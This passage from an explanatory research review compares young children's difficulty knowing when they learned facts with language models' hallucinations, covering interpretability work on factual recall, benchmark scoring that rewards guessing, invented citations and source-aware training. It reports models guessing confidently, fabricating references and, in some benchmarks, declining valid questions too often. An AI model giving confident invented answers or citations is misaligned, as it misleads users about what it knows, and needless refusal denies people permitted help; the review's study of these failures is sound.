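Friedman and Lyon also gave the children clues to the date of an imaginary event, so that they didn't have to remember anything. After hearing that it was hot outside when somebody lost a book, 87% of the first-graders, who were about seven, correctly inferred that it was summer. Only 27% of the preschoolers did. The first-graders could often interpret a clue to the date, but they rarely remembered an accurate one. By contrast, in the tunnel game that tested how children know what they know, many children remembered what had happened but could not draw the inference.

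The children usually guessed instead of admitting they did not know. Preschoolers said "don't know" to only 14% of the questions about time of day, and first-graders to 23%. Many also justified their guesses. Across all the questions about time, 74% of the first-graders' explanations cited something that would have been relevant, such as the weather or an activity, but only 29% cited something that was or could have been true. Even the explanations that could have been true were often doubtful. Several children said the leaves had been off the trees, though these children had been indoors watching a demonstration at the time.

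A sensible-sounding reason is therefore poor evidence that a child remembers the date. Children who recalled more about the demonstrations were also generally no better at dating them, so remembering an event well does not mean knowing when it happened.

### Changing the question

The children in the "always knew it" experiments might have had some sense of when they learned a fact but been unable to use it to answer the question. Tang, Bartsch and Nunez tested this in 2007 by asking 4- to 6-year-olds two kinds of questions about new knowledge. The children were right 81% of the time on distance questions, such as "Which have you known about longer, X or Y?", but only 44% of the time on location questions, such as "Did you know X yesterday?" In a 2012 experiment by Tang and Bartsch, 4- and 5-year-olds scored 83% on distance questions and 35% on location questions.

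However, the distance questions offered two choices, while the location questions asked for a yes or no. Other research had found that children aged three to five do better with two choices. A child who tends to say yes would also get "Did you know X yesterday?" wrong, whatever they remembered. That tendency could have exaggerated the difference, but it can't be the whole explanation, because 70% of the children in the 2012 experiment correctly said no when asked whether they had play dough the day before.

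Tang and colleagues removed this confound by giving both questions the same two choices. They ran two activity sessions a week apart for children aged three to five. In one session, the children learned that grambees eat grass and how to zwib, coloured a picture of a grambee, and posed for a photograph while zwibbing. In the other, they did the same with another invented animal, the wug, and a movement called hinking. A few minutes after the second session, an interviewer named the two animal facts and asked about them in two ways:

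- **Location:** which of the two the child had learned "before today"
- **Distance:** which of the two the child had learned "a longer time ago"

The right answer to both is the fact from the earlier session, so the questions require the same information.

In the first experiment, 26 children averaged 1.53 out of 2 on the distance questions and 1.00 on the location questions when asked about things they had learned. Guessing would give 1.00. The wording made no reliable difference for things they had done, such as colouring the picture. The second experiment had 29 children from poorer school districts and reversed the order of the sessions. Their scores for learning and doing combined averaged 1.25 on distance and 0.87 on location.

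The advantage of distance questions remained but was smaller, at 27 percentage points in the first experiment and 19 in the second, compared with 37 and 48 in the earlier studies. The question format may explain part of the drop, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Both results only just reached statistical significance, and the main analysis in the first experiment included only 19 children.

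Even so, some children evidently knew which fact was older but did not use this knowledge when the question included the words "before today". Time words are hard for young children partly because the day that "yesterday" refers to keeps changing, as *Back to Reality* points out. A researcher could make a similar comparison with a language model by asking which of two events came first and then asking for the date of each.

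Distance questions don't always help. According to a National Science Foundation summary of Taylor's later research, young children also had difficulty telling whether they had known the colour name "green" longer than "chartreuse", which they had learned a minute earlier. That should have been easier than comparing two facts learned a week apart. The summary attributes the errors to a conceptual difficulty rather than a wish to look knowledgeable. Tang's results show that wording matters, but they don't rule out a conceptual difficulty.

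### Does the fact lose its lesson?

Adults know that Paris is the capital of France but rarely remember learning it. People at first remember the occasion on which they learned a fact, but later the fact becomes part of their general knowledge and they lose its connection to that occasion. Conway and colleagues called this the "remember-to-know shift" in a 1997 study of psychology undergraduates. If the shift happened within minutes in young children, it would explain why a new fact feels old to them. It would also explain why they are better at reporting when they received a sticker, since that is an event rather than general knowledge.

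Tang and colleagues argue against this explanation. If the shift were that fast, children should have been worse at dating what they had learned than what they had done, but they were not reliably worse in either experiment. The earlier advantage for stickers may have arisen because a present is exciting and the child is still holding it when asked. However, most scores in Tang's experiments were close to chance, which left little room for a difference to appear.

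Studies of staged lessons provide better evidence. In *I Remember When You Taught Me That!*, by Tang and colleagues, children had two lessons four or five days apart. Two or three days after the second lesson, they described a memory of how they had learned the answer in 27.8% of their responses. Of the children, 73% did so at least once. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 4- to 9-year-olds answered questions about everyday facts, most of which they had learned months before. They said they remembered the moment of learning in 35% of their responses overall, and in 25% among the 4- and 5-year-olds. The researchers had not staged those lessons, so they could not compare the children's memories with what had happened. But many of the memories from the staged lessons lasted for days, so the shift can't generally be immediate.

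In *That was last time!*, Bemis and Leichtman (2019) compared children's memories immediately after a lesson and after a delay. In their first study, 30 children aged 4 and 5 learned the facts but had significant difficulty reporting how and when they had learned them, even though the interviewer asked right after each lesson. In the second, 79 children had one lesson and answered questions either immediately or two to three days later. The 5-year-olds were more accurate after the delay, while the 4-year-olds did about equally well at both times.

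The 5-year-olds' improvement is the opposite of what a rapid shift predicts, because a lost connection should not come back after two days. Perhaps a lesson is easier to think of as a separate event once other things have happened since. Whatever the reason, the 5-year-olds who were questioned straight away probably had more information about the lesson than they managed to report.

### Facts about categories

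Some new facts seem more familiar to children than others. Sutherland and Cimpian (2015) taught 4- to 7-year-olds facts about whole categories, such as "opossums make their homes in foliage", and facts about individuals, such as "this opossum makes his home in foliage". Children more often thought they had already known the category facts, according to the University of Illinois in *Learning categorical information gives children a feeling of déjà vu*. Older children were better at recognising that they had learned something new, but the gap between the two kinds of fact was no smaller for them.

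Cimpian suggests that children assume facts about categories are important and widely known, so they feel as if they must have known them all along. This fits with the children in the 1994 study who expected others to know the new animal facts. The wording of some items may also have helped children recognize the specific facts as new. In *Older (but not younger) preschoolers understand that knowledge differs between people*, Caza, Atance and Bernstein (2016) quote a pair in which the category fact was that dogs get sick after eating carbamates and the specific version began "Last night, this dog got sick". A child could work out that something from last night was recent news, though the opossum example has no such clue.

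Another possibility is that children remember less of the learning episode when a fact applies to a whole category. Riggs, Kalish and Alibali (2014), in *When You've Seen One, Have You Seen Them All?*, showed children a picture of a person and said either "This is Binisha. She lives in the mountains" or "This is a Binisha. Binishas live in the mountains." After a short game, the children picked out the person and the fact from similar alternatives. Preschoolers were more likely to remember the fact when it was about a group, but less likely to remember the person in the picture. Six- and seven-year-olds showed neither difference. Children's illusion that they have long known a category fact does not shrink up to age seven, so poorer memory for the episode probably can't fully explain it.

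Young children may also not realize that they once didn't know what they know now. Caza and colleagues asked 48 children questions such as "When you were a baby, did you know that clocks told time?" The 5-year-olds mostly said no, the 4-year-olds were at chance, and the 3-year-olds tended to say yes. Children did no better when asked about another baby. No child could answer by remembering what they knew at six months old, so the older ones must have reasoned about how people acquire knowledge. Some 3-year-olds may simply have preferred to say yes, although the researchers excluded children who failed control questions such as "Do fish have feet?"

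A language model would similarly have to infer when it learned a fact in training, because it can't check whether an earlier version of its weights contained the fact. At most, it could base the inference on dates in the text or on text about its own training.

Sutherland worries that children who don't notice they have learned something won't revise it if it turns out to be wrong. *Knowing-it-all but still learning* provides some indirect evidence against this. In two studies of 4- to 11-year-olds and college students, young children were more overconfident about what they knew, believing for example that they knew what "chartreuse" meant, but they were also more willing to revise their beliefs. The evidence is indirect because overestimating what one knows is different from being wrong about when one learned it.

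## Why does a language model answer when it does not know?

Language models often guess when they could say "I don't know", much like the children who tried to date the egg demonstration. They do this partly because of how they recall facts and because they don't reliably detect when they have none to recall. It is also partly due to how developers train and grade them.

### How a model recalls a fact

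Given the text "The capital of France is", almost any language model will continue with "Paris". The model processes the text in a series of layers, with separate activations for each word. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward sublayers transform the activations at each word separately. The model predicts the next word from its activations at "is", so what it has stored about France must reach those activations.

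*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) traced facts to feed-forward sublayers in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, which here is "France". Edits to a fact worked best at that point. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then followed the information from word to word. In the France example, the steps they describe would be:

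1. The early layers enrich the activations at "France" until they encode many things associated with the country.
2. The relation, "the capital of", reaches the last word, "is".
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out "Paris" from what the activations at "France" encode.

Geva and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts that it got right. Stopping the last word from drawing on the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from drawing on the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. In GPT-2, the subject's activations ranked the right answer only about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads selected the answer rather than just passing it along.

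Later work complicates this account. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward sublayers and the attention heads themselves also store facts. They cite a 2023 study in which Peter Hase and others could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where it seemed to be stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found attention heads that respond to the relation and almost ignore the subject. With "the capital of", such heads would favour Rome and Madrid as well as Paris. Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

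A newer model can also combine facts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated components for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with components for California, it answered "Sacramento".

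None of these steps requires a record of where the model learned the fact. In the Dallas example, the two facts could come from different documents, neither of which contains the whole answer. The source would be a separate fact to recall, with a relation such as "was first reported by", so a model can have a fact without its source.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

The same machinery can produce an answer about a subject the model has no information on, because some heads promote answers of the right type whatever the subject. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked the chat assistant which sport he plays, it wrote that it was sorry but could find no record of him. Something in the model must distinguish names it can answer questions about from names it can't.

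Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for that signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

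In all four categories, some components were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Intervening on these components changed the model's behavior. In the smallest model, strengthening the unknown-name component made the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that component from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name component reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about a nonexistent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

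The unknown-name component also reduces the answer-extracting heads' attention to the name, which interferes with the third step of recall. But both signals concern the name as a whole, and under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, a model can know a player and still lack the fact a user asks for.

Lindsey and colleagues found an error of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, components that favour declining to answer are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and components for familiar names suppress them. "Michael Jordan" triggers this suppression, which lets the model answer "Basketball", while "Michael Batkin" does not.

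The researchers asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, and it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. For Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-name components were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these components enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently recognised Karpathy's name without being able to recall a paper by him.

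The explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the components far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and activating the unknown-name components did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. Their method also gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the model's "I don't know" component becomes more active when the model role-plays a child, even for a question it can answer, so the component's activity does not depend only on what the model knows.

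If recognising a name can suppress a refusal, models should make more errors about real but obscure things than about invented ones. *HalluHard* (2026) found this pattern in short questions about the arts and about research, where models declined more often when the item was invented. The wording of the question also matters. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models explained the meaning of non-existent concepts 33.4% of the time, but answered falsely only 16.2% of the time when asked whether such a concept existed. A question about meaning presupposes that the concept exists, and the models often accepted this even when they could have rejected it.

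Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten open models decide whether to answer a question. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin a reply such as "I don't know". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and components in later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to prevent one.

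A small classifier trained on the activations of these components was 12.2 percentage points better than the models at deciding when to answer. The activations therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable that the models did not fully use. However, the questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information, so none directly tested whether a model can tell that it lacks a fact somebody else knows. The results also do not fit easily with a refusal that is on by default, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Perhaps different models decide whether to answer in different ways.

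### Is this familiarity mistaken for recollection?

Psychologists distinguish recollection, which brings back details of an experience, from familiarity, the sense of having met something before. Someone who finds a face familiar can wrongly conclude that they met that person at a particular party. The Karpathy error looks similar, because recognising the name led the model to give an answer that should have required more specific information.

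The parallel is only partial, because a model does not recollect learning the answer even when it answers correctly, as with "Basketball". A closer human counterpart is the feeling of knowing, in which someone is sure they could produce an answer before they have found it. Familiar words in the question can cause this feeling. The young children who wrongly believed they knew what "chartreuse" meant made a similar mistake.

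The model misjudges whether it has the fact at all. This is a failure of monitoring, but not yet of source monitoring. In this respect it resembles the failure to check retrieved memories that Moscovitch proposed as a partial explanation for confabulation.

### Why guessing pays

The main rival explanation is that models guess because their training first makes errors about rare facts unavoidable and then rewards guessing. As an example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

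Their argument begins with pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a list in which half of the statements are true and half are random errors. The model's probabilities can sort the list if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a small threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

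error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is small if the model puts about as much probability on statements above the threshold as the training text does.

Suppose a model can't distinguish some true birthdays from false ones, and these true birthdays make up 20% of the birthday statements in its training text. They fall below the threshold, and a calibrated model gives about 20% of its own probability to statements below the threshold. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and only one right one, so nearly all of that probability goes to errors. The formula includes a factor of 2 because true statements make up only half of the list, so misclassifying 20% of them means misclassifying 10% of the list.

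The share of facts that appear only once in the training data helps predict how many errors a model will make. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get "The capital of France is" wrong because country capitals appear many times. The birthday estimate uses a method of Alan Turing's, which takes the share of things seen once as an estimate of the probability that the next thing will be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived a lower limit on such errors, and later work extended it to questions and to "I don't know" answers.

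The proof doesn't show that errors are inevitable in a finished chatbot. A model that always says "I don't know" makes none, though it is badly calibrated in this sense. Developers also train models further to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many errors remain because most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give both a wrong answer and "I don't know" a score of zero.

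Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It knows 60 of the answers, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a one-in-four chance of being right. The table shows how it would score on average.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

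If an error loses *L* points and a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing gains *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* points on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If errors carry no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile, but with a penalty of 3 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but could still rank it below a fair answer with invented details.

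In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers tested the consequences on four leading models from late 2025. They describe a simple way to reduce errors by having a model answer twice and decline if its answers disagree. They applied this method to 4,326 factual questions. The net score below is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly.

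| Model | Right answers, before → after | Net score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 |

The method improved every model's net score but lowered each model's percentage of right answers, so a developer who chose models by accuracy alone would reject it. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing in current models it caused.

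*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports that merely stating the scoring rule in the question raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22 when the penalty for an error was 1 point. Some of the wrong answers were therefore guesses that the models could withhold. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. They evidently couldn't judge well enough which of their answers were right. Perhaps models trained mainly for accuracy never learn to make that judgement, but this experiment can't show whether that is the reason.

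### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Models must answer from parametric memory, without searching. A net score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero.

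Models have since improved a lot. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so comparing scores across the two versions understates their progress.

The model with the most right answers can still make more errors than others. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies about 59% right answers and fewer than 5% wrong ones. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of only 4%.

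A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines almost every question it can't answer. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a model with only about a billion weights.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time. Gemma gave false ones almost 59% of the time and Llama 30%, because Llama declined more often. Models can also be too cautious. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. In PhantomBench, the models that most often declined questions about non-existent concepts also tended to decline relatively often when the concepts were real.

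### Which errors guessing explains

Kalai and colleagues' account covers many errors that look like failures of source monitoring. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. For a model, the title and year of a little-known dissertation are rare facts, like a birthday. So are the names of the statistics article's authors, which Claude got wrong in the music publishers' case. A model that tends to guess will supply plausible details when it has seldom or never seen the real ones.

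The account does less to explain why the model guessed about Karpathy but declined to answer about Batson. If errors carried no penalty, guessing would have had at least as much expected credit as declining in both cases. The known-name signals help explain which questions the model guesses on, so the two explanations complement each other here.

Some wrong answers are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model can repeat a common human misconception from its training data, which Kalai and colleagues recognise as a separate cause of error. Source monitoring could help here, since a person who remembers that a claim came from a joke or an unreliable website can discount it. Kalai and colleagues also attribute some errors to models that are poorly suited to a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the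 question contained all the information needed.

Rarity in training also can't explain why a model misidentifies the source of text in its context. The models that Ranjan and colleagues tested often misidentified the source of their own words. A habit of guessing would explain why they answered, but not why they lacked a better answer.

Researchers could separate guesses from other source errors by asking a model for a source and stating a penalty for naming the wrong one. As the penalty rises, a model that was guessing should say "I don't know" more often. If it keeps naming the same wrong source, something in the model probably favours that source. Models remain overconfident even at high penalties, so the researchers would also need to ask about equally rare ordinary facts. Source errors would need a separate explanation only if they persisted more often than errors about those facts.

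## Can a language model name the document or person that taught it a fact?

Ordinary training does little to make a language model link a fact to the document that stated it, because the model only has to predict the text. If a web page includes the fact that a group of rhinos is called a "crash" but does not name its own author or address, the model can learn to predict every word on the page without learning where the page came from. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, point out that developers normally train models on text separated from its origin. Some documents contain citations, but these give sources only for borrowed statements and leave the rest of the document unlabeled.

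The model also learns many facts from more than one page. An encyclopedia and a quiz site may both mention the rhinos, and training on each changes the same weights. The repetition makes the fact easier to recall but obscures which page the model learned it from. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that current models generally can't trace what they write to its source documents.

Most models will still supply a reference if a user asks for one. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions with and without a request for references. The models gave no formal citations in the 3,030 answers where none were requested. When references were requested, between 11.4% and 56.8% of each model's citations did not match a real work. These rates are slightly too high, because Naser checked a sample of 75 works classed as invented and found that 8 existed. Every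 model did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones, which have had longer to appear in other documents. Different models also tended to invent different works, and a work named by at least three models was real 95.6% of the time.

### Invented works and real works with the wrong authors

A false reference can describe a nonexistent paper or credit a real paper to the wrong people. A model can invent a paper if it has learned only what papers in the field tend to look like, but it must usually have learned something about a particular paper to give its real title with the wrong authors.

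In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. They looked for each title in four indexes of published research and checked whether the identifier the model gave led to the same paper.

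Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the researchers could not find. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0% gave a real title without a working identifier. The models declined in the remaining 1.7%. Among the real papers with working identifiers, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. The models typically gave the right first author and made up the others.

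Models that were equally good at naming real papers could differ greatly in how well they knew the authors:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those papers | Everything right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, 10.2% of the time, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. None of the models was released after May 2026, and the five released that year invented 35.3% of their references on average.

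The passages may have made the task unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the published reference that the researchers removed was itself made up, so there may have been no real paper that fitted well. The models rarely reproduced those references and usually made up different ones.

A model may see a paper's title many times in training but its coauthors' names only rarely, because writers often name only the first author in their text. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found a pattern consistent with this. He asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely right, 68 described real papers with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. The more citations a paper had, the more accurately the model described it. The model began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation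 counts, but coauthors and journals only at around 1,000 citations.

Niimi could not measure how often a paper appears in the training text, so citation counts are only a stand-in. They matter even when a model can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found that models with web search were 27.7 percentage points less accurate on recent papers than on popular ones.

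Niimi also found that citation counts made no difference to whether the model gave the right year, and suggests that it guesses the year from when a topic was most active. But his instructions asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four of the wrong records he analyses in detail are dated 2023, so the model may have copied the year from the sample.

Invented references often contain real parts. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing method, it combined two real researchers' names, part of a real title and a real journal, all from different works. In another case, it named the researchers who wrote two well-known papers on generative adversarial networks, a type of image-generating model, but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. The wrong source resembles the right ones, as when a child confuses two similar speakers, but the child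 names a real person, while the model merged its sources into a paper that does not exist.

### False references in published papers

If a model chooses authors by plausibility, it should tend to name well-known people when it invents references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a study of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and preprints. When the names in an apparently invented reference matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the people named in comparable real references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a reference in a computing education paper that had a real title and venue but listed prominent scholars in the field instead of the actual authors.

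This supports the prediction that models fall back on typical sources. However, the real references in the affected papers were also skewed towards prominent researchers, so a model may tend to recommend famous people's work whether or not it has lost track of a source.

Estimates of how many false references are published vary with the method. An audit published in *The Lancet* in 2026 checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 articles, according to a statement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found fabricated references in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

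Zhao and colleagues estimate a far higher number, 146,932 false references in 2025 alone. They measured the share of titles that had no match in the databases, subtracted the share from before chatbots were common, and projected the excess from August to the end of the year. They also included preprints, which the *Lancet* audit left out.

Neither figure measures how often models make such errors, since authors catch some before publication. Researchers also can't always tell whether a model was responsible. The *Lancet* audit could not determine the cause, and *Practical Neurology* lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) among the possibilities. Zhao and colleagues did find more false references in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. But they looked only for titles that don't exist, so their count largely misses real papers credited to the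 wrong authors.

### Training a model to cite

Researchers have mostly dealt with the problem by having models look documents up. A 2025 survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), counted just 25 studies of attribution from memory, and 18 of those only evaluated existing models. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, instead tried to teach a model intrinsic citation, which means naming the training document that supports an answer without looking anything up. Their procedure had four steps:

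1. They continued the training of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100,000 artificial documents. Each document gave facts about two to four fictional people, and each fact appeared in only one document.
2. They put an identifier in every document. It consisted of the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".
3. For half of the documents, they trained the model to answer questions and then give the identifier.
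4. They tested it on questions about the other half.

Putting the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document worked badly, even though the model could answer most of the questions when the identifier was at the end. In that position, the identifier followed the whole document, whereas the test gave the model only a single fact to go on. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, and the model then cited the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers. With random numbers as identifiers, which contain no clue to the people's names, the figure was 39.8%.

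The repeated identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single identifier at the end of a document could also work if the model first recited the rest of the document. This resembles fuzzy-trace theory's idea that people retrieve a source along with the exact words, but a simpler explanation is that reciting the document brings the model to the point where the identifier came next.

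The model also needed several versions of each document, which Khalifa and colleagues made by reordering the sentences without rewording the facts. Reordering probably helped because the model could no longer use one fixed sequence to predict the identifier and had to link it to the individual facts. When the researchers instead copied facts into other documents, the model answered more questions correctly but got no better at citing. Facts on the web are also repeated across pages with different origins, so this repetition can strengthen a model's knowledge without helping it name a source.

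### Citing real documents

Khalifa and colleagues' artificial documents were short and uniform. For *CitePretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from about 392 million tokens (pieces of words) of more varied text. Its four sets of questions are based on Wikipedia, ordinary web pages, scientific papers, and fictional documents written after the models' original training. The model must answer each question and cite a document by title. The software restricts it to titles in the collection, so it can cite the wrong document but can't invent one.

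As a baseline, Huang and colleagues appended titles to the documents and continued training. They then added two kinds of exercise, which other language models wrote from the same documents:

- **Forward, from source to fact:** the model sees a document's title in a question and has to answer from what the document said.
- **Backward, from fact to source:** the model has to write an answer that combines facts from two to four documents and give the title after each fact.

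The table shows how often citations were correct for versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Every version was also trained to answer questions with citations.

| Extra training on the documents | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Titles appended | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
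| Forward exercises | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Backward exercises | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Both kinds of exercise | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Both kinds of exercise together helped most on scientific papers, raising the score by 30 points over appended titles and by 32 points over no extra training. About two thirds of the citations were still wrong. Among the models trained on the whole collection, the best result on any of the four sets was 40.9%, which a model twice the size achieved on the Wikipedia questions.

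The scoring was somewhat too strict for the scientific papers and fictional documents, because only the document used to write the question counted as correct. In a check on the fictional documents, 7% of answers cited a different document that also supported them.

Wikipedia was the exception before any extra training. Its titles are usually the names of their subjects, so a model can often guess the title from the question. Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether the trained model was just picking the title that sounded most like its answer. Using a version trained only on the fictional documents, they ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to each question and answer. The right title came 208th on average. The model cited correctly 55.9% of the time when the right title was among the most similar, and 40.0% when it was among the least. It evidently used similarity where it could,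 but it had also learned links between facts and titles.

Some of its mistakes still look like plausible guesses. Asked about internet access in Boston, it cited a document called "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" when the right one had Boston in its title. For the date of a basketball game in Copenhagen, it cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen. Others are stranger. It explained quite well why online communities fall apart as they grow, but cited a document about the far right in Canada for several of the points.

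Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model could name a fictional document when given its exact words:

| Extra training | Given the whole document | Given part of it | Given a question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles appended | 27.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Titles appended, more repetition | 74.6% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Both kinds of exercise | 95.2% | 72.8% | 54.2% |

With appended titles, a quoted passage was hardly a better clue to the source than an answer in the model's own words, and in one case it was slightly worse. This suggests that exact wording does little to help a model identify the source. More repetition helped mainly when the model was given the whole document, as it had been in training. A model that can identify the source of a complete text may therefore still be unable to identify the source of a quotation from it.

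GPT-4.1 did far better at answering questions about the scientific papers than at citing them, scoring 93.0% for its answers and 0% for its citations. But Huang and colleagues had not trained it on their documents and could not restrict its citations to their list of titles. It may also have learned the facts from other papers or textbooks, in which case the paper they counted as correct was never its source.

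### Checking where a fact came from

A reader can check whether a cited document exists and supports the claim, but it is harder to find out whether the model learned the claim from that document. Shaier and colleagues want citations that let people verify an answer, even if the cited document did not cause the model to give it, while Khalifa and colleagues want the model to name the document where it learned the fact.

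To find where a model might have learned a fact, an outsider could search the training text, if the developer makes it available. Huang and colleagues mention OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training documents, even among trillions of tokens. A match shows that the model could have learned the passage from that document, but not which document mattered if thousands contain it. The search also misses facts that the model has rephrased.

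Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced an answer. For any text, researchers can calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more probable. Training on a document moves the weights a small step, of size *η*, along that document's gradient. This changes the log-probability of the answer by roughly

*η* × (gradient of the document · gradient of the answer)

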